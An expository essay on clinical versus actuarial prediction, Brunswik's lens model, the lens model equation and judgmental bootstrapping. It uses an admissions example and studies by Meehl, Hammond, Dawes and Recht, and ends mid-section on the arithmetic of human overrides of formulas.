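# Lens models, judgmental bootstrapping and clinical versus actuarial prediction: what they say about combining human and machine judgment

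## What is compared: judges, formulas and models of judges

Clinical versus actuarial prediction is a long-running dispute in psychology over whether an experienced person or a formula should combine several pieces of information about a case into a forecast. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, on parole, psychiatric diagnosis, college grades, bankruptcy and many other subjects, and in most comparisons the formula did as well as the expert or better. Two related ideas developed alongside this research. The lens model describes how a person draws conclusions from imperfect signs. Judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method, replaces a person with an equation that imitates the person's opinions. The dispute matters again wherever a doctor, loan officer or court judge works with an AI system and disagrees with it.

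### Four ways to predict a student's grades

Suppose an admissions officer knows four things about each applicant to a college: rank in the high-school class (as a percentile), score on an aptitude test (out of 100), a rating of the letters of recommendation (1 to 5) and a rating of the interview (1 to 5). The college wants to know what grade average the applicant will have after a year, on a scale from 0 to 4. That average is the *criterion*, the outcome to be predicted. The four facts are *cues*, pieces of information that may help to predict it. One applicant has a rank of 80, a test score of 60, letters rated 3 and an interview rated 5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

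The officer can read the file, think it over and write down a prediction, say 3.4. In this literature, a *judge* is anyone who predicts this way, by weighing the information informally. The term also covers a language model that reads the file and offers an opinion, since nobody has written down the weights it gives to the cues.

Or the college can take the records of earlier students, whose cues and grades it knows, and fit an equation to them. Linear regression is the usual method. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, and it picks the weights that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual grades, summed over all the past students, as small as possible. The result might be:

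predicted grade = 0.4 + 0.015 × rank + 0.012 × test + 0.05 × letters + 0.02 × interview

For this applicant, the equation gives 2.57. The equation is a *formula*, a term that also covers simpler methods, such as a point score on an index card, and more complex ones, such as a machine-learning system.

A third way uses the same regression with one change. In place of the grades that earlier students earned, the college enters the grades that the officer predicted for them. The equation that comes out is a *model of the judge*:

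predicted rating = 0.3 + 0.010 × rank + 0.005 × test + 0.10 × letters + 0.30 × interview

The model weights the interview heavily because the officer does, whether or not interviews are related to grades. For this applicant the model gives 3.2, while the officer gave 3.4. The officer's usual weights do not explain the difference, which could reflect insight into this applicant or something irrelevant, such as the officer's mood that day. Judgmental bootstrapping means using the model's 3.2 instead of the officer's 3.4.

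Finally, the college can combine the officer's prediction with the formula's. It might average the officer's 3.4 and the formula's 2.57 to get 2.99. Or it might show the officer the 2.57 and ask for a new prediction, in which case nobody knows in advance how much the formula will count.

The idea of writing an equation for a person goes back to Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist of perception, who held that people infer the things they care about from cues that are each only partly reliable. In 1955 his student Kenneth Hammond applied this idea to the judgments of clinical psychologists. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes his data, in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from a Rorschach test, where patients say what they see in inkblots. Hammond fitted one equation to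 the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and another to each clinician's estimates, using the same four Rorschach cues in every equation. He built each clinician's equation on 39 patients and then used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between the predictions and the clinicians' estimates was 0.85.

That figure measures how closely the equations reproduced the clinicians' estimates, not how accurate they were. Those estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the IQ scores.

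### Measuring accuracy

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when predictions and outcomes rise and fall together exactly along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation between a judge's predictions and the criterion is usually called *achievement*, the term Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues use in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. The lens model equation, a later addition to Hammond's scheme, breaks achievement into parts.

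In the autumn of 1939 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin followed 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades by putting two cues, high-school rank and a college aptitude score, into a regression equation. Five counsellors divided up the same students and made their own predictions. They had the two cues as well as an interviewer's notes, an interest inventory, a personality inventory, further tests and an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and they talked to each student before classes began. According to the extracts from Paul Meehl's 1954 book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, while the clerk's correlated 0.45 and 0.70.

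Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for. Among the men, that share was about 12 per cent for the counsellors and about 20 per cent for the clerk. The sample included only 73 men, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this difference. Meehl saw no significant difference in 1954, but Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, called the difference among the men significant.

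Correlation does not penalise an officer who predicts every grade half a point too high, because the predictions still rise and fall with the outcomes. In another study that Meehl reviewed, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen and tended to overestimate them. The researcher measured the average size of the error, which does penalise overestimates. Such overestimates would be harmless to a college that only wants to rank its applicants, but not to one that admits everybody above a fixed predicted grade.

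A comparison can also unfairly favor the formula. Regression fits its weights partly to chance patterns in the cases it is given, so an equation will look more accurate on those cases than on new ones. In an example from Meehl's book, skilled readers assessed clients from a first interview. A crude index of their ratings correlated 0.62 with the clients' later progress in the cases used to build it, and 0.52 in 47 new ones. A fair comparison has to use the figure from new cases. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) also accept, in place of a test on new cases, equal weights, which are not fitted to the data, or a sample so large that chance hardly affects the weights. Sarbin's equation was tested on new cases, since its weights came from an earlier group of students.

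### Collecting information and combining it

The same skilled readers also predicted directly, from the same interviews, which clients would make progress. Their predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. So they could rate the separate factors well enough for a rough index to work, but could not combine them into a valid prediction themselves.

Most confusions in this field come from failing to separate collecting information from combining it. Hoffman, a psychologist who studied how clinicians reason, described diagnosis as collecting, evaluating and assimilating information. A person can do the collecting and a formula the rest. The terms *clinical* and *mechanical* refer only to how the information is combined. In clinical prediction a person combines it in their head, even if every item is a test score. Mechanical prediction uses a fixed rule that always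 gives the same output for the same input, and it is still mechanical if every item is somebody's impression.

*Actuarial* or statistical prediction is mechanical prediction whose rule comes from the recorded outcomes of past cases. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the rules for a tax credit as an example of rules that are mechanical but not actuarial, because they apply fixed thresholds to income and expenses without using statistics. The model of the judge is also mechanical but not actuarial, since its weights come from opinions rather than recorded outcomes.

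A judge's impressions can be useful cues in a formula. In a 1941 study of shock therapy for schizophrenia, which Grove and Meehl describe, a 30-item scale predicted recovery. Some items were as impressionistic as a psychiatrist's rating of whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense, and the scale treated them like any other data. In 1972 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn had pathologists look at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They rated each slide on nine features and also gave an overall rating of severity. Dawes and colleagues report that the overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a statistical combination of the pathologists' ratings had a modest one. The pathologists' ratings of the features therefore contained useful information that was lost in their overall ratings.

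Making observations and combining them are not always easy to separate. A doctor's note that a patient "looks ill" may be a single observation to feed into the formula, or the doctor may already have combined a dozen observations to reach it. Dawes and colleagues raise this difficulty without resolving it, and remark that nearly every input to a statistical model has passed through some human coding. In practice, the final prediction still counts as mechanical if a rule gives the note a fixed weight.

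### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reduced this comparison to one question in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Recht restates it as whether actuarial rules or clinical judgment predict more accurately when the possible outcomes are few and the data are fixed. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with making the question central to applied psychology.

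The outcomes have to form a short list, such as whether or not a parolee will commit another crime, or whether a student will pass or fail. A formula can predict them because somebody can count how often each outcome occurred in past cases. "What is troubling this patient?" is a different kind of question, and Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for answering it.

Both sides must also have the same data. Studies have often broken this rule, almost always by giving the judge more, as happened with Sarbin's counsellors. In a majority of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the clinician had all the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinician. When a formula beats a better-informed judge, the extra information cannot explain the result. A win for the judge is weaker evidence, because the extra information could explain it and the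 formula might have done better still with the same facts.

The score is also an average over many cases, and this was the condition that clinicians resisted. Gordon Allport, a psychologist of personality, had argued in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because whether he reoffends depends on reasons of his own. A decade later, however, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued that if every patient were unique, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients either, and clinical experience would be worth as little as statistics. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. The prisoner has every reason to care about the odds even though he will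 play only once.

That reply convincingly shows that frequencies should guide a single choice when the chooser knows nothing further about the case, but not that the average is all that matters. Recht accepts Meehl's result but argues that the statistical rule wins almost by definition once both sides agree to measure success by averages.

Meehl denied in 1957, and again in 1986, that he wanted clinicians abolished. Readers have often taken him to want this, but his book gives that reading little support. He wrote there that more research was needed to find out in which situations each method does better, and he declined to endorse Sarbin's more sweeping verdict. On Recht's reading, he hoped to hand over part of the clinician's work and so make the rest easier. A clinician who says "this one is different" may be right, but Meehl insisted on checking by counting how often such claims have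 turned out to be true. The book's famous closing line, that "always the actuary will have the final word", means that the actuary audits the clinician's record, and that a clinician whose record is good enough passes.

### The final call

The college still has to turn a prediction into a decision. Suppose it admits everyone with a predicted average of at least 2.9. The applicant would get in on the officer's prediction of 3.4 but not on the formula's 2.57. Grove and Meehl describe the same situation in a dental school, where a candidate does well on an equation but the dean's committee does not favour him. They point out that saying the school relies on both methods doesn't help, because it cannot both admit the candidate and turn him down.

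The *final call* is the power to make the decision once the person's judgment and the formula's recommendation are both known. If the person has the final call, they may follow the recommendation or depart from it (an *override*). The whole procedure then counts as clinical prediction, however good the formula, because the last step takes place in somebody's head. If the formula has the final call, the officer may still rate the interviews but cannot change the decision after that.

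The remaining option is to combine the two predictions using a rule that people set before they see the case. Under an equal average of the officer's and the formula's predictions, the result is 2.99 and the applicant is admitted, but giving the formula three-quarters of the weight lowers the result to 2.78 and the applicant is not admitted. Both rules are mechanical and treat the officer's opinion as a fifth cue.

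A fixed rule can also divide the cases between a formula and human judges. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, compared his department's graduate admissions committee with simple formulas. A statistical cut-off could have removed 55 per cent of the applicants whom the committee considered and later rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The department decided to let the formula reject applicants and the committee choose among the rest. Dawes first tested this for a year. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but included some from below it who had other strengths. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got a rating that gave them a real chance of admission. The trial showed that the cut-off agreed with the committee, but not that the applicants below it would have failed, since they never enrolled. Lewis Goldberg,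 a colleague at Oregon, had earlier compared novices and experts with many mechanical schemes for reading a personality test. He later sent prospective applicants a revised formula and the chances of admission at different scores, so that those with no prospects could save the application fee.

Those with formal authority over a decision may not be the ones who effectively make it. In the late 1970s, the Pennsylvania parole board had ultimate responsibility for releasing prisoners, and it received recommendations from an interviewer who had met them. In a study of 743 of its decisions, cited by Dawes and colleagues, the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one.

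## The lens model and its equation

The lens model began in research on vision. When a friend walks away, the image on the observer's retina shrinks, but the friend does not seem to get smaller. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy, and Brunswik studied it early in his career. The observer cannot measure the friend's height from a distance and has only signs of it, such as the size of the image, the clarity of the outline and the objects nearby, any of which can mislead.

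### Brunswik's picture

Brunswik's diagram has the hidden fact on the left, the person's judgment on the right and a column of cues between them. Lines spread out from the fact to the cues and come together again at the judgment, like light from a point that a convex lens brings to a focus. In the college example, the student's future grades are on the left, the officer's prediction is on the right, and rank, test score, letters and interview are in the middle. Each line on the left shows how strongly a cue is related to the grades, and each line on the right shows how heavily the officer relies on that cue. An arc joining the two ends represents achievement.

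Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to Fritz Heider, a colleague of Brunswik's who sketched it in his private notebooks, and they consider it somewhat misleading to give Brunswik sole credit. Experiments and measurement were central to Brunswik's work but did not concern Heider. Brunswik also marked "stray causes" and "stray effects" on the diagram. Stray causes are things other than the hidden fact that affect the cues, such as the strength of the rest of the class, which affects a student's class rank. Stray effects are things other than the cues that affect the judgment, which may include how tired the officer is.

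Brunswik's theory, *probabilistic functionalism*, concerns how well people and animals achieve their goals in environments where cues are not fully reliable. People learn to use several cues and to let one stand in for another, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. A clinician has to do this because two patients with the same illness may have different symptoms. Brunswik attributed errors partly to the person but more fundamentally to the loose connection between cues and facts, so he wanted psychologists to study the environment as carefully as the person.

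This led him to a rule for experiments called *representative design*. Psychologists sample people so that they can generalise to other people, and Brunswik argued that they should sample situations for the same reason. The usual experiment varies one factor and holds the others constant, which removes the correlations that people rely on outside the laboratory. Dhami and Mumpower describe a 1987 study by Hammond and colleagues that came closer to Brunswik's rule. Twenty-one highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways from ten cues, such as lane width. The researchers took eight of the cues from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes. The criterion was each highway's accident rate over seven years.

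Few researchers followed the rule, and Hammond admitted that he had not always followed it himself. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, a statistical review of 78 lens model papers, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found that the cues were unrelated to one another in 62 per cent of the laboratory tasks they could classify and in none of the field tasks.

### From perception to clinical judgment

Hammond's 1955 paper was the first to use the lens model outside perception. Earlier studies had mostly examined how accurate clinicians were, but Hammond wanted to know how they achieved whatever accuracy they had. He proposed treating the clinician as a measuring instrument whose properties researchers could study like those of any other instrument.

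The study of the ten clinicians who estimated intelligence from Rorschach tests covered both halves of the lens, which are how the cues related to IQ and how the clinicians used the cues. The best equation for predicting the patients' IQ scores from the four Rorschach cues had a multiple correlation of 0.479 with those scores, barely above the clinicians' median correlation of 0.47. But the clinicians used the cues differently, with some relying on cues that had no relation to IQ and others neglecting cues that were related to it.

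In a second study, clinicians used psychological tests to predict how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Hammond had no record of the outcome, so he could only compare a medical clinician's equation with a psychologist's. This one-sided design shows how a judge weights the cues but not how accurate the judge is. According to Dhami and Mumpower, it became the most common use of the lens model.

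### Deriving the equation

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published the first lens model equation in 1964. *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (Tucker, 1964) put the equation into the simpler form that researchers now use.

Take a set of cases with known outcomes and k cues, X₁ to X_k. Let O be the criterion and J the judge's prediction, and fit one linear regression to each, using the same cues:

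O = a + b₁X₁ + … + b_kX_k + u = F + u

J = c + d₁X₁ + … + d_kX_k + v = M + v

F is the output of the best linear formula, and M is the output of the model of the judge. The remainder u is the part of the outcome that the weighted cues do not account for, and v is the corresponding part of the judgment.

Now rescale O and J so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This does not affect any correlation, and it makes the correlation between O and J equal to their covariance. Achievement is therefore

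r_a = cov(F + u, M + v) = cov(F, M) + cov(F, v) + cov(u, M) + cov(u, v)

The two middle terms are zero. Least-squares regression always leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue in the equation, because otherwise a change in that cue's weight would have reduced the error further. F and M are both weighted sums of the same cues, so v is uncorrelated with F and u is uncorrelated with M. (This step fails if the two regressions use different cues.)

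A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. R_e, the predictability of the criterion, is the correlation between O and F. Since O has a variance of 1, F has a variance of R_e² and u has the rest, 1 − R_e². In the same way, M has a variance of R_s², where R_s is the judge's consistency, and v has a variance of 1 − R_s². With G for the correlation between F and M (matching) and C for the correlation between u and v (unmodelled agreement), the two surviving terms give the lens model equation:

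r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

The accuracy of the model of the judge is the correlation between O and M. This equals cov(F, M) divided by the standard deviation of M, or G·R_e·R_s / R_s = G·R_e.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of cases and any judge, however the judge thinks. Disagreements about it concern what the four terms mean.

### A worked example

If G, R_e and R_s are all 0.80 and C is 0.05, the linear part is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.512. These values are close to the averages that Karelaia and Hogarth found across 259 judgment tasks. Each remainder has a variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the square root of the product of the two variances is also 0.36, and the second part is 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018. The judge's achievement is the sum of the two parts, 0.53.

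The model of the judge applies the judge's own weights in the same way every time, which raises accuracy from 0.53 to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Replacing those weights with the best linear formula's weights raises it to 0.80, but this is possible only if somebody has recorded outcomes.

### What each term diagnoses

A low R_e means that the cues predict the outcome poorly, at least when a formula adds them up. Training the officer would not change this. The college would have to find a better cue, or a formula that allows for curved relationships and interactions between cues.

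R_e limits achievement only when C is zero, although Dhami and Mumpower call it the upper limit. It is a limit for someone who uses only the listed cues and adds them up. In their account of Hammond's data, the clinicians' median correlation with the IQ scores rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when they could also read what the patients had said during the Rorschach test, well above the 0.479 that the best linear equation reached with the four scored cues. Because the linear part of achievement can never exceed R_e, at least 0.16 of the clinicians' 0.64 had to come from the C term in an analysis based on those four cues.

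A low G means that the judge gives the cues the wrong relative weights, as when the officer relies on interviews and the grades depend on class rank. The remedy is to tell the judge how the cues are related to the criterion. In a 1965 experiment by Todd and Hammond, people made eight blocks of 25 predictions. After each block, some were told how well each cue predicted the criterion and how heavily they had relied on it. They had significantly higher achievement than those told only the right answers. Karelaia and Hogarth later pooled the learning studies and found that information about the task helped. They found no evidence that right answers alone helped, or that describing the judge's own weights did.

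People learn slowly from being told the right answers because in an uncertain task a good prediction often turns out wrong. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer suggested that people react by changing their weights after each noisy answer, so that an unpredictable task makes their judgments erratic too. Karelaia and Hogarth did find a correlation of 0.52 between R_e and R_s in the 45 field tasks for which they had figures, but they found no such relation in the laboratory tasks.

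The first study to use the equation shows how it can change a conclusion. Grebstein had asked clinicians at three levels of training to predict the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues, and had concluded that performance did not improve with experience. Hammond, Hursch and Todd reanalysed his data in 1964. The three groups hardly differed in R_s or C, but the more sophisticated clinicians had higher G, so they had learned something about which cues mattered. The reanalysis also put R_e at 0.79, which leaves the clinicians a lot of room for improvement. But with ten cues and only 30 patients, even cues unrelated to IQ would produce a multiple correlation of about 0.6 by chance, and the usual correction lowers 0.79 to about 0.65.

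G can also be high for a judge who has the weights wrong. Suppose grades depend only on class rank, the officer looks only at the test score, and rank and test score have a correlation of 0.9. G is then 0.9, although the officer ignores the only cue that matters. The mistake would become apparent if the college began to recruit from schools where rank and test scores were not correlated. The psychologist John Castellan criticised the usual reading of G for a related reason. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign of the problem in their data, but they point out that many of the tasks had only two or three cues, which were often unrelated.

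R_s measures how well a weighted sum of the listed cues reproduces the judge's predictions. A low R_s has several possible explanations, and R_s alone cannot distinguish between them. The most obvious is noise, meaning that the officer would rate the same file differently on another day. The model of the judge removes noise, and asking the officer twice and averaging the answers reduces it. R_s is also low if the officer consistently uses a cue that the researcher did not list, or uses the listed cues in some way other than adding them up.

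Repeating some cases helps to separate noise from systematic judgment that the model misses. In a postal survey by Dhami and Ayton, 81 British court judges made bail decisions in 41 hypothetical cases, seven of which were duplicates. If noise is independent between occasions, the highest R_s a judge can reach is the square root of the correlation between the first and second answers. An officer whose repeated ratings correlate 0.64 therefore cannot exceed an R_s of 0.80, and if R_s is 0.80, noise explains the whole shortfall from 1. If the officer gives identical ratings both times and R_s is still 0.80, there is no noise, and the model would be discarding something systematic. Dhami and Mumpower report that repeat correlations are generally moderate, so noise is usually part of the explanation.

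C shows whether what the model discards would help predict grades. It is positive if students who did better than the formula predicted also tended to get higher ratings than the officer's usual weights would imply. One possible reason is that the officer had private information, and may have learned in conversation, for example, that an applicant was ill for most of the last school year and has since recovered. Another is that grades and the officer's ratings both follow a curve that straight-line equations miss. Perhaps increases in test scores above 80 make no further difference to either.

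A researcher can try to tell these apart by adding curved terms and combinations of cues to both regressions. If C then drops to near zero, the officer was using the listed cues in a nonlinear way. The difference matters for dividing work between people and machines, because a more flexible formula, such as a machine-learning system, can learn a curve from past records, but no formula can use a fact nobody entered. A judge adds nothing to the best linear formula when C is zero.

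### When the model of the judge beats the judge

The model of the judge does better than the judge when G·R_e is larger than r_a. Substituting the lens model equation for r_a and moving the linear part to the other side gives the condition

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from their own weights. The right side is the accuracy the judge gains when those departures happen to be correct. The model removes both, so it is more accurate than the judge if the loss is larger than the gain.

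In the worked example, the left side is 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.128 and the right side is C × 0.36. The model is more accurate than the judge as long as C is below about 0.36, and the example assumed 0.05. The judge would be more accurate than the best linear formula only if C were above 0.80.

The threshold changes with the other terms. If the judge's R_s were 0.95, little noise would be left to remove, and the judge would beat the model with a C of more than 0.17. If instead only R_e changed, to 0.50, the threshold would be about 0.15, because a less predictable criterion leaves more for a judge's extra knowledge to explain. Across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, the model's advantage grew with R_e and shrank as R_s and C rose, but this pattern mostly follows from the algebra, since they calculated the advantage from the same terms.

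Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined this kind of algebra with evidence on how the terms are related in practice. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and that people can therefore apply it blindly where they have no record of outcomes and so cannot fit an ordinary formula. But they cannot measure G or C without outcomes either, so they have to assume that the new task resembles the old ones. If the judge's weights are unrelated to the criterion, G is zero and the model cannot predict the criterion. If G is negative, the judge's policy is harmful, and the model applies it without the noise that had weakened it.

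A model of the judge, like any fitted equation, must be tested on new cases. Karelaia and Hogarth accept this and treat G·R_e as an estimate.

### Why a good fit does not reveal how the judge thinks

Linear equations fit most judges well, but this doesn't show that judges weigh and add cues in their heads. In 1960, Hoffman called the equation a *paramorphic* representation of the judge, meaning that it reproduces the judgments without necessarily describing the process that led to them. Hammond, Hursch and Todd nonetheless wrote in 1964 that the clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to multiple regression.

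A linear equation can correlate highly with the officer's ratings even if the officer does not weigh or add anything. Suppose the officer rates an applicant high if the class rank is above the median and low if it is not, and ignores everything else. If the ranks, suitably scaled, follow a bell curve, a linear equation will correlate 0.80 with these ratings. This is the same R_s as in the worked example, but here the ratings come from a strict rule with no noise in it. Replacing this officer with a linear model would substitute one fixed policy for another without making the ratings more consistent.

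Dhami and Mumpower cite several later studies, including the one on bail, in which a rule of this kind, which may stop at a single cue, successfully described people's decisions. They also quote Hammond's 1996 admission that he had overemphasised regression, since the lens model does not require it. Regression has difficulty representing vicarious functioning because it gives each cue the same weight in every case, whereas Brunswik expected people to rely on one cue in one case and on a substitute in the next.

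Asking the judges does not settle the matter either. Hammond's clinicians could not accurately state the weights they gave to the cues. But in later experiments by Reilly and Doherty, people were quite successful at picking out their own weights from a set that included other people's. They apparently had some insight into their own policy that they could not put into numbers.

Bootstrapping can still work despite this, because a college does not need a true account of the officer's thoughts to make accurate predictions. A true account matters more when a court or hospital uses the equation to explain someone's decision.

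### Errors that correlations miss

All the terms in the equation are correlations, so a constant overestimate does not affect them. It does affect the average squared error, which splits into parts for level, spread and correlation:

mean squared error = (difference between the averages of J and O)² + (s_J − s_O)² + 2·s_J·s_O·(1 − r_a)

Here s_J and s_O are the standard deviations of the predictions and the outcomes in their original units. Suppose both are 0.6 grade points, the officer is half a point too high on average, and r_a is 0.53. The error is then 0.25 + 0 + 0.34 = 0.59. The model of the judge has the same average prediction as the judge, because regression preserves the average, and its standard deviation is R_s times the judge's. With the figures from the worked example, its error is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.47. Bootstrapping reduces the part of the error that depends on correlation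 but leaves the overestimate unchanged. To remove the overestimate, the college would need some recorded grades, and could then subtract half a point from each prediction.

Stewart and Lusk extended the lens model in 1994 to include measures of both kinds of bias. Hall and Oppenheimer's *Error Parsing* (2015) replaced the correlations with absolute differences, so the results are in dollars or grade points. In the notation above, the judge's total error is |O − J|, the error due to the cues is |O − F|, the error due to wrong weights is |F − M|, and the error due to inconsistency is |J − M|. The parts do not add up to the total because an error in one direction can cancel an error in the other.

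Their experiment shows that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about consistency. They asked 109 people online to estimate the value of 25 used cars, once from age and mileage and once with the car's original price as well. With the extra cue, the average error in dollars, which is what a buyer would care about, rose from $3,542 to $3,998, and the part due to inconsistency rose from $1,530 to $3,217. But inconsistency measured by correlation, as 1 − R_s², fell from 0.38 to 0.28. Both results can hold if the estimates also became more spread out, because R_s depends on the scatter around the judge's policy relative to the total spread of the judgments.

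Correlation also weights errors in both directions equally. Karelaia and Hogarth list this as a limitation, particularly for field studies, because a parole board may consider releasing a dangerous prisoner much worse than holding a harmless one.

Yes-or-no judgments need a further adjustment, since ordinary linear regression is designed for quantities. In a Brunswik Society newsletter, Hamm and Yang describe a version of the equation based on logistic regression, which predicts probabilities. They tried it on nurses' judgments of whether emergency patients were at risk. The logistic version suited the data better in principle but had only a small practical advantage over the ordinary equation.

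In the same newsletter, Jason Beckstead of the University of South Florida describes a "bifocal" lens model for clinicians who first judge a patient's risk and then decide whether to act, for example by calling a hospital's rapid response team. He found little or no relation between how accurately clinicians judged risk and how closely their decisions followed their own judgments. Some clinicians who could judge risk accurately did not always rely on those judgments when deciding what to do.

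## What theory says a judge can add to a formula

Lens model studies compare a judge with one kind of formula, a weighted sum of cues. Recht's argument covers every formula. It implies that a judge cannot improve on the best formula if both have the same data and success means a good average score.

### Why averages favour the formula

Suppose the college wants to predict whether each student will pass the first year. Let y be 1 for a student who passes and 0 for one who fails, and let p be the predicted probability of a pass. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is (p − y)², so lower scores are better. Following Meehl's way of posing the problem, Recht assumes that students with the same recorded data must get the same prediction and that the college judges a method by its average score over all students.

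Now sort the students into groups with identical records. If a share q of a group passes, the group's average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), reflects the different outcomes of students whose records look the same, and it doesn't depend on p. The other term is zero when p equals q. The overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size, and the college can choose each group's prediction separately, so the best prediction for each group is its own pass rate.

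In a group where 70 per cent pass, predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average score of 0.21. A more confident prediction of 0.9 gives 0.25, and predicting that everyone is certain to pass gives 0.30.

Other scores lead to other predictions, but these still depend only on q. For instance, if the college counts correct yes-or-no calls, it should predict a pass for everyone in any group where more than half pass. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the idea that people who choose the measure of success also determine the best procedure, whether or not they realise it. He finds it unsurprising that statistical methods win when predictions are scored statistically.

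His claim that statistical rules win "almost by definition" is somewhat stronger than the derivation supports. The derivation proves that some rule based on the recorded data does at least as well as any judge who has only those data, but it does not prove that the college's formula is that rule, so researchers still had to run comparisons. The college only learns this year's pass rates at the end of the year, so it has to estimate them from the results of enough earlier students. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts already produce 1,024 groups, many of which would contain few past cases or none. If a college estimates a group's pass rate from n earlier students, chance errors add q(1 − q)/n to the expected score. Regression and machine learning reduce this problem by pooling information across groups, but they can get the overall pattern wrong.

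The assumption of equal predictions for equal records also matters, because real judges don't behave this way. An officer may give two students with identical records different chances. If p varies within a group, with an average of p̄, the group's score becomes

q(1 − q) + (p̄ − q)² + Var(p) − 2·Cov(p, y)

The officer's score worsens with the variance of the predictions and improves with their covariance with the outcomes. If the predictions vary with the officer's mood, the covariance is about zero and the variation worsens the score by Var(p). Varying the predictions improves the score only if the covariance is more than half the variance, which, apart from luck, requires the officer to know something that is not in the record.

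### Recht's reservations

Recht does not want formulas to make the final decision, partly because populations change faster than people update the formulas. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because old ones lose accuracy, but medical risk scores become ineffective within years and may remain unchanged for decades.

Dawes and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this objection. They called it a simple error to believe that nobody can modify a formula in response to feedback, and pointed out that clinicians often get no systematic feedback. Their main example is Donald Rubin's 1980 analysis of 82 law schools over three years. Rubin predicted students' performance from college grades and an admission test, and moved each school's weights partway towards the average of all the schools. On new data, these weights generally predicted better than either the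 school's own weights from the year before or the overall average.

This is a good answer where outcomes arrive regularly, as grades do, but it is less convincing between a change and the first outcomes that reveal it. An officer who has heard that the college is about to adopt stricter marking knows something that no past record contains. Under Meehl's rules, this fact should also go into the formula, but somebody has to notice it and have the authority to add it. The reservation therefore applies mainly to formulas that nobody maintains.

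Recht also worries that practitioners who keep deferring to software will lose their expertise, tire of entering data and become complacent. He does not estimate the size of these effects. They would not invalidate the derivation, which takes the data as given, but they could make the data worse. For example, the formula for Hodgkin's disease relied on pathologists' ratings of biopsy slides. If pathologists stopped practising that skill, the formula would become less accurate.

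His most serious reservation is that a score leaves things out. A doctor or court judge may consider benefits that nobody recorded, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. A college that scores predictions by first-year grades will get the best predictions of those grades, even if it also wants other things from its students. If an admissions officer admits a promising violinist with a low predicted average, poor grades would not show that the decision was wrong. These omissions are a reason to change the score or to leave certain decisions to people, but they are no reason to think that the officer predicts grades better than the formula does.

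### The broken leg

The best-known argument for letting people depart from a formula comes from Meehl's book. In Grove and Meehl's version, a sociologist's equation for leisure activities gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to 0.84. Facts that are decisive but too rare to have been included in the formula are now called broken-leg cues.

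Grove and Meehl concede that many different facts, each of them rare, could together affect a sizeable share of cases. As noted earlier, Meehl's reply was to count how often people are right when they claim to have found an exception.

The broken leg also differs from most claimed exceptions in that anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how it affects mobility. When an admissions officer overlooks an applicant's poor marks because the applicant "has matured since then", the officer could be wrong about the maturity, and even a correct impression might have little to do with grades. Grove and Meehl think that people who cite the broken leg to defend ordinary clinical hunches are deceiving themselves.

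Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong the evidence has to be. A probability of 0.84 means odds of 5.25 to 1 that the professor goes out. To make staying in more likely than going out, a new fact must be more than 5.25 times as common among people like him who stay in as among those who go out. A hip cast easily meets this threshold, but a remark at lunch about feeling tired probably does not. If the formula's probability were 0.55, a fact only 1.3 times as common among those who stay in would be enough. If it were 0.95, the fact would have to be more than 19 times as common.

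### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases and is right in 800. A person reviews them and reverses 100, of which the formula had 70 right and 30 wrong. The reversals lose 70 correct predictions and gain 30, so the number of correct predictions falls to 760.

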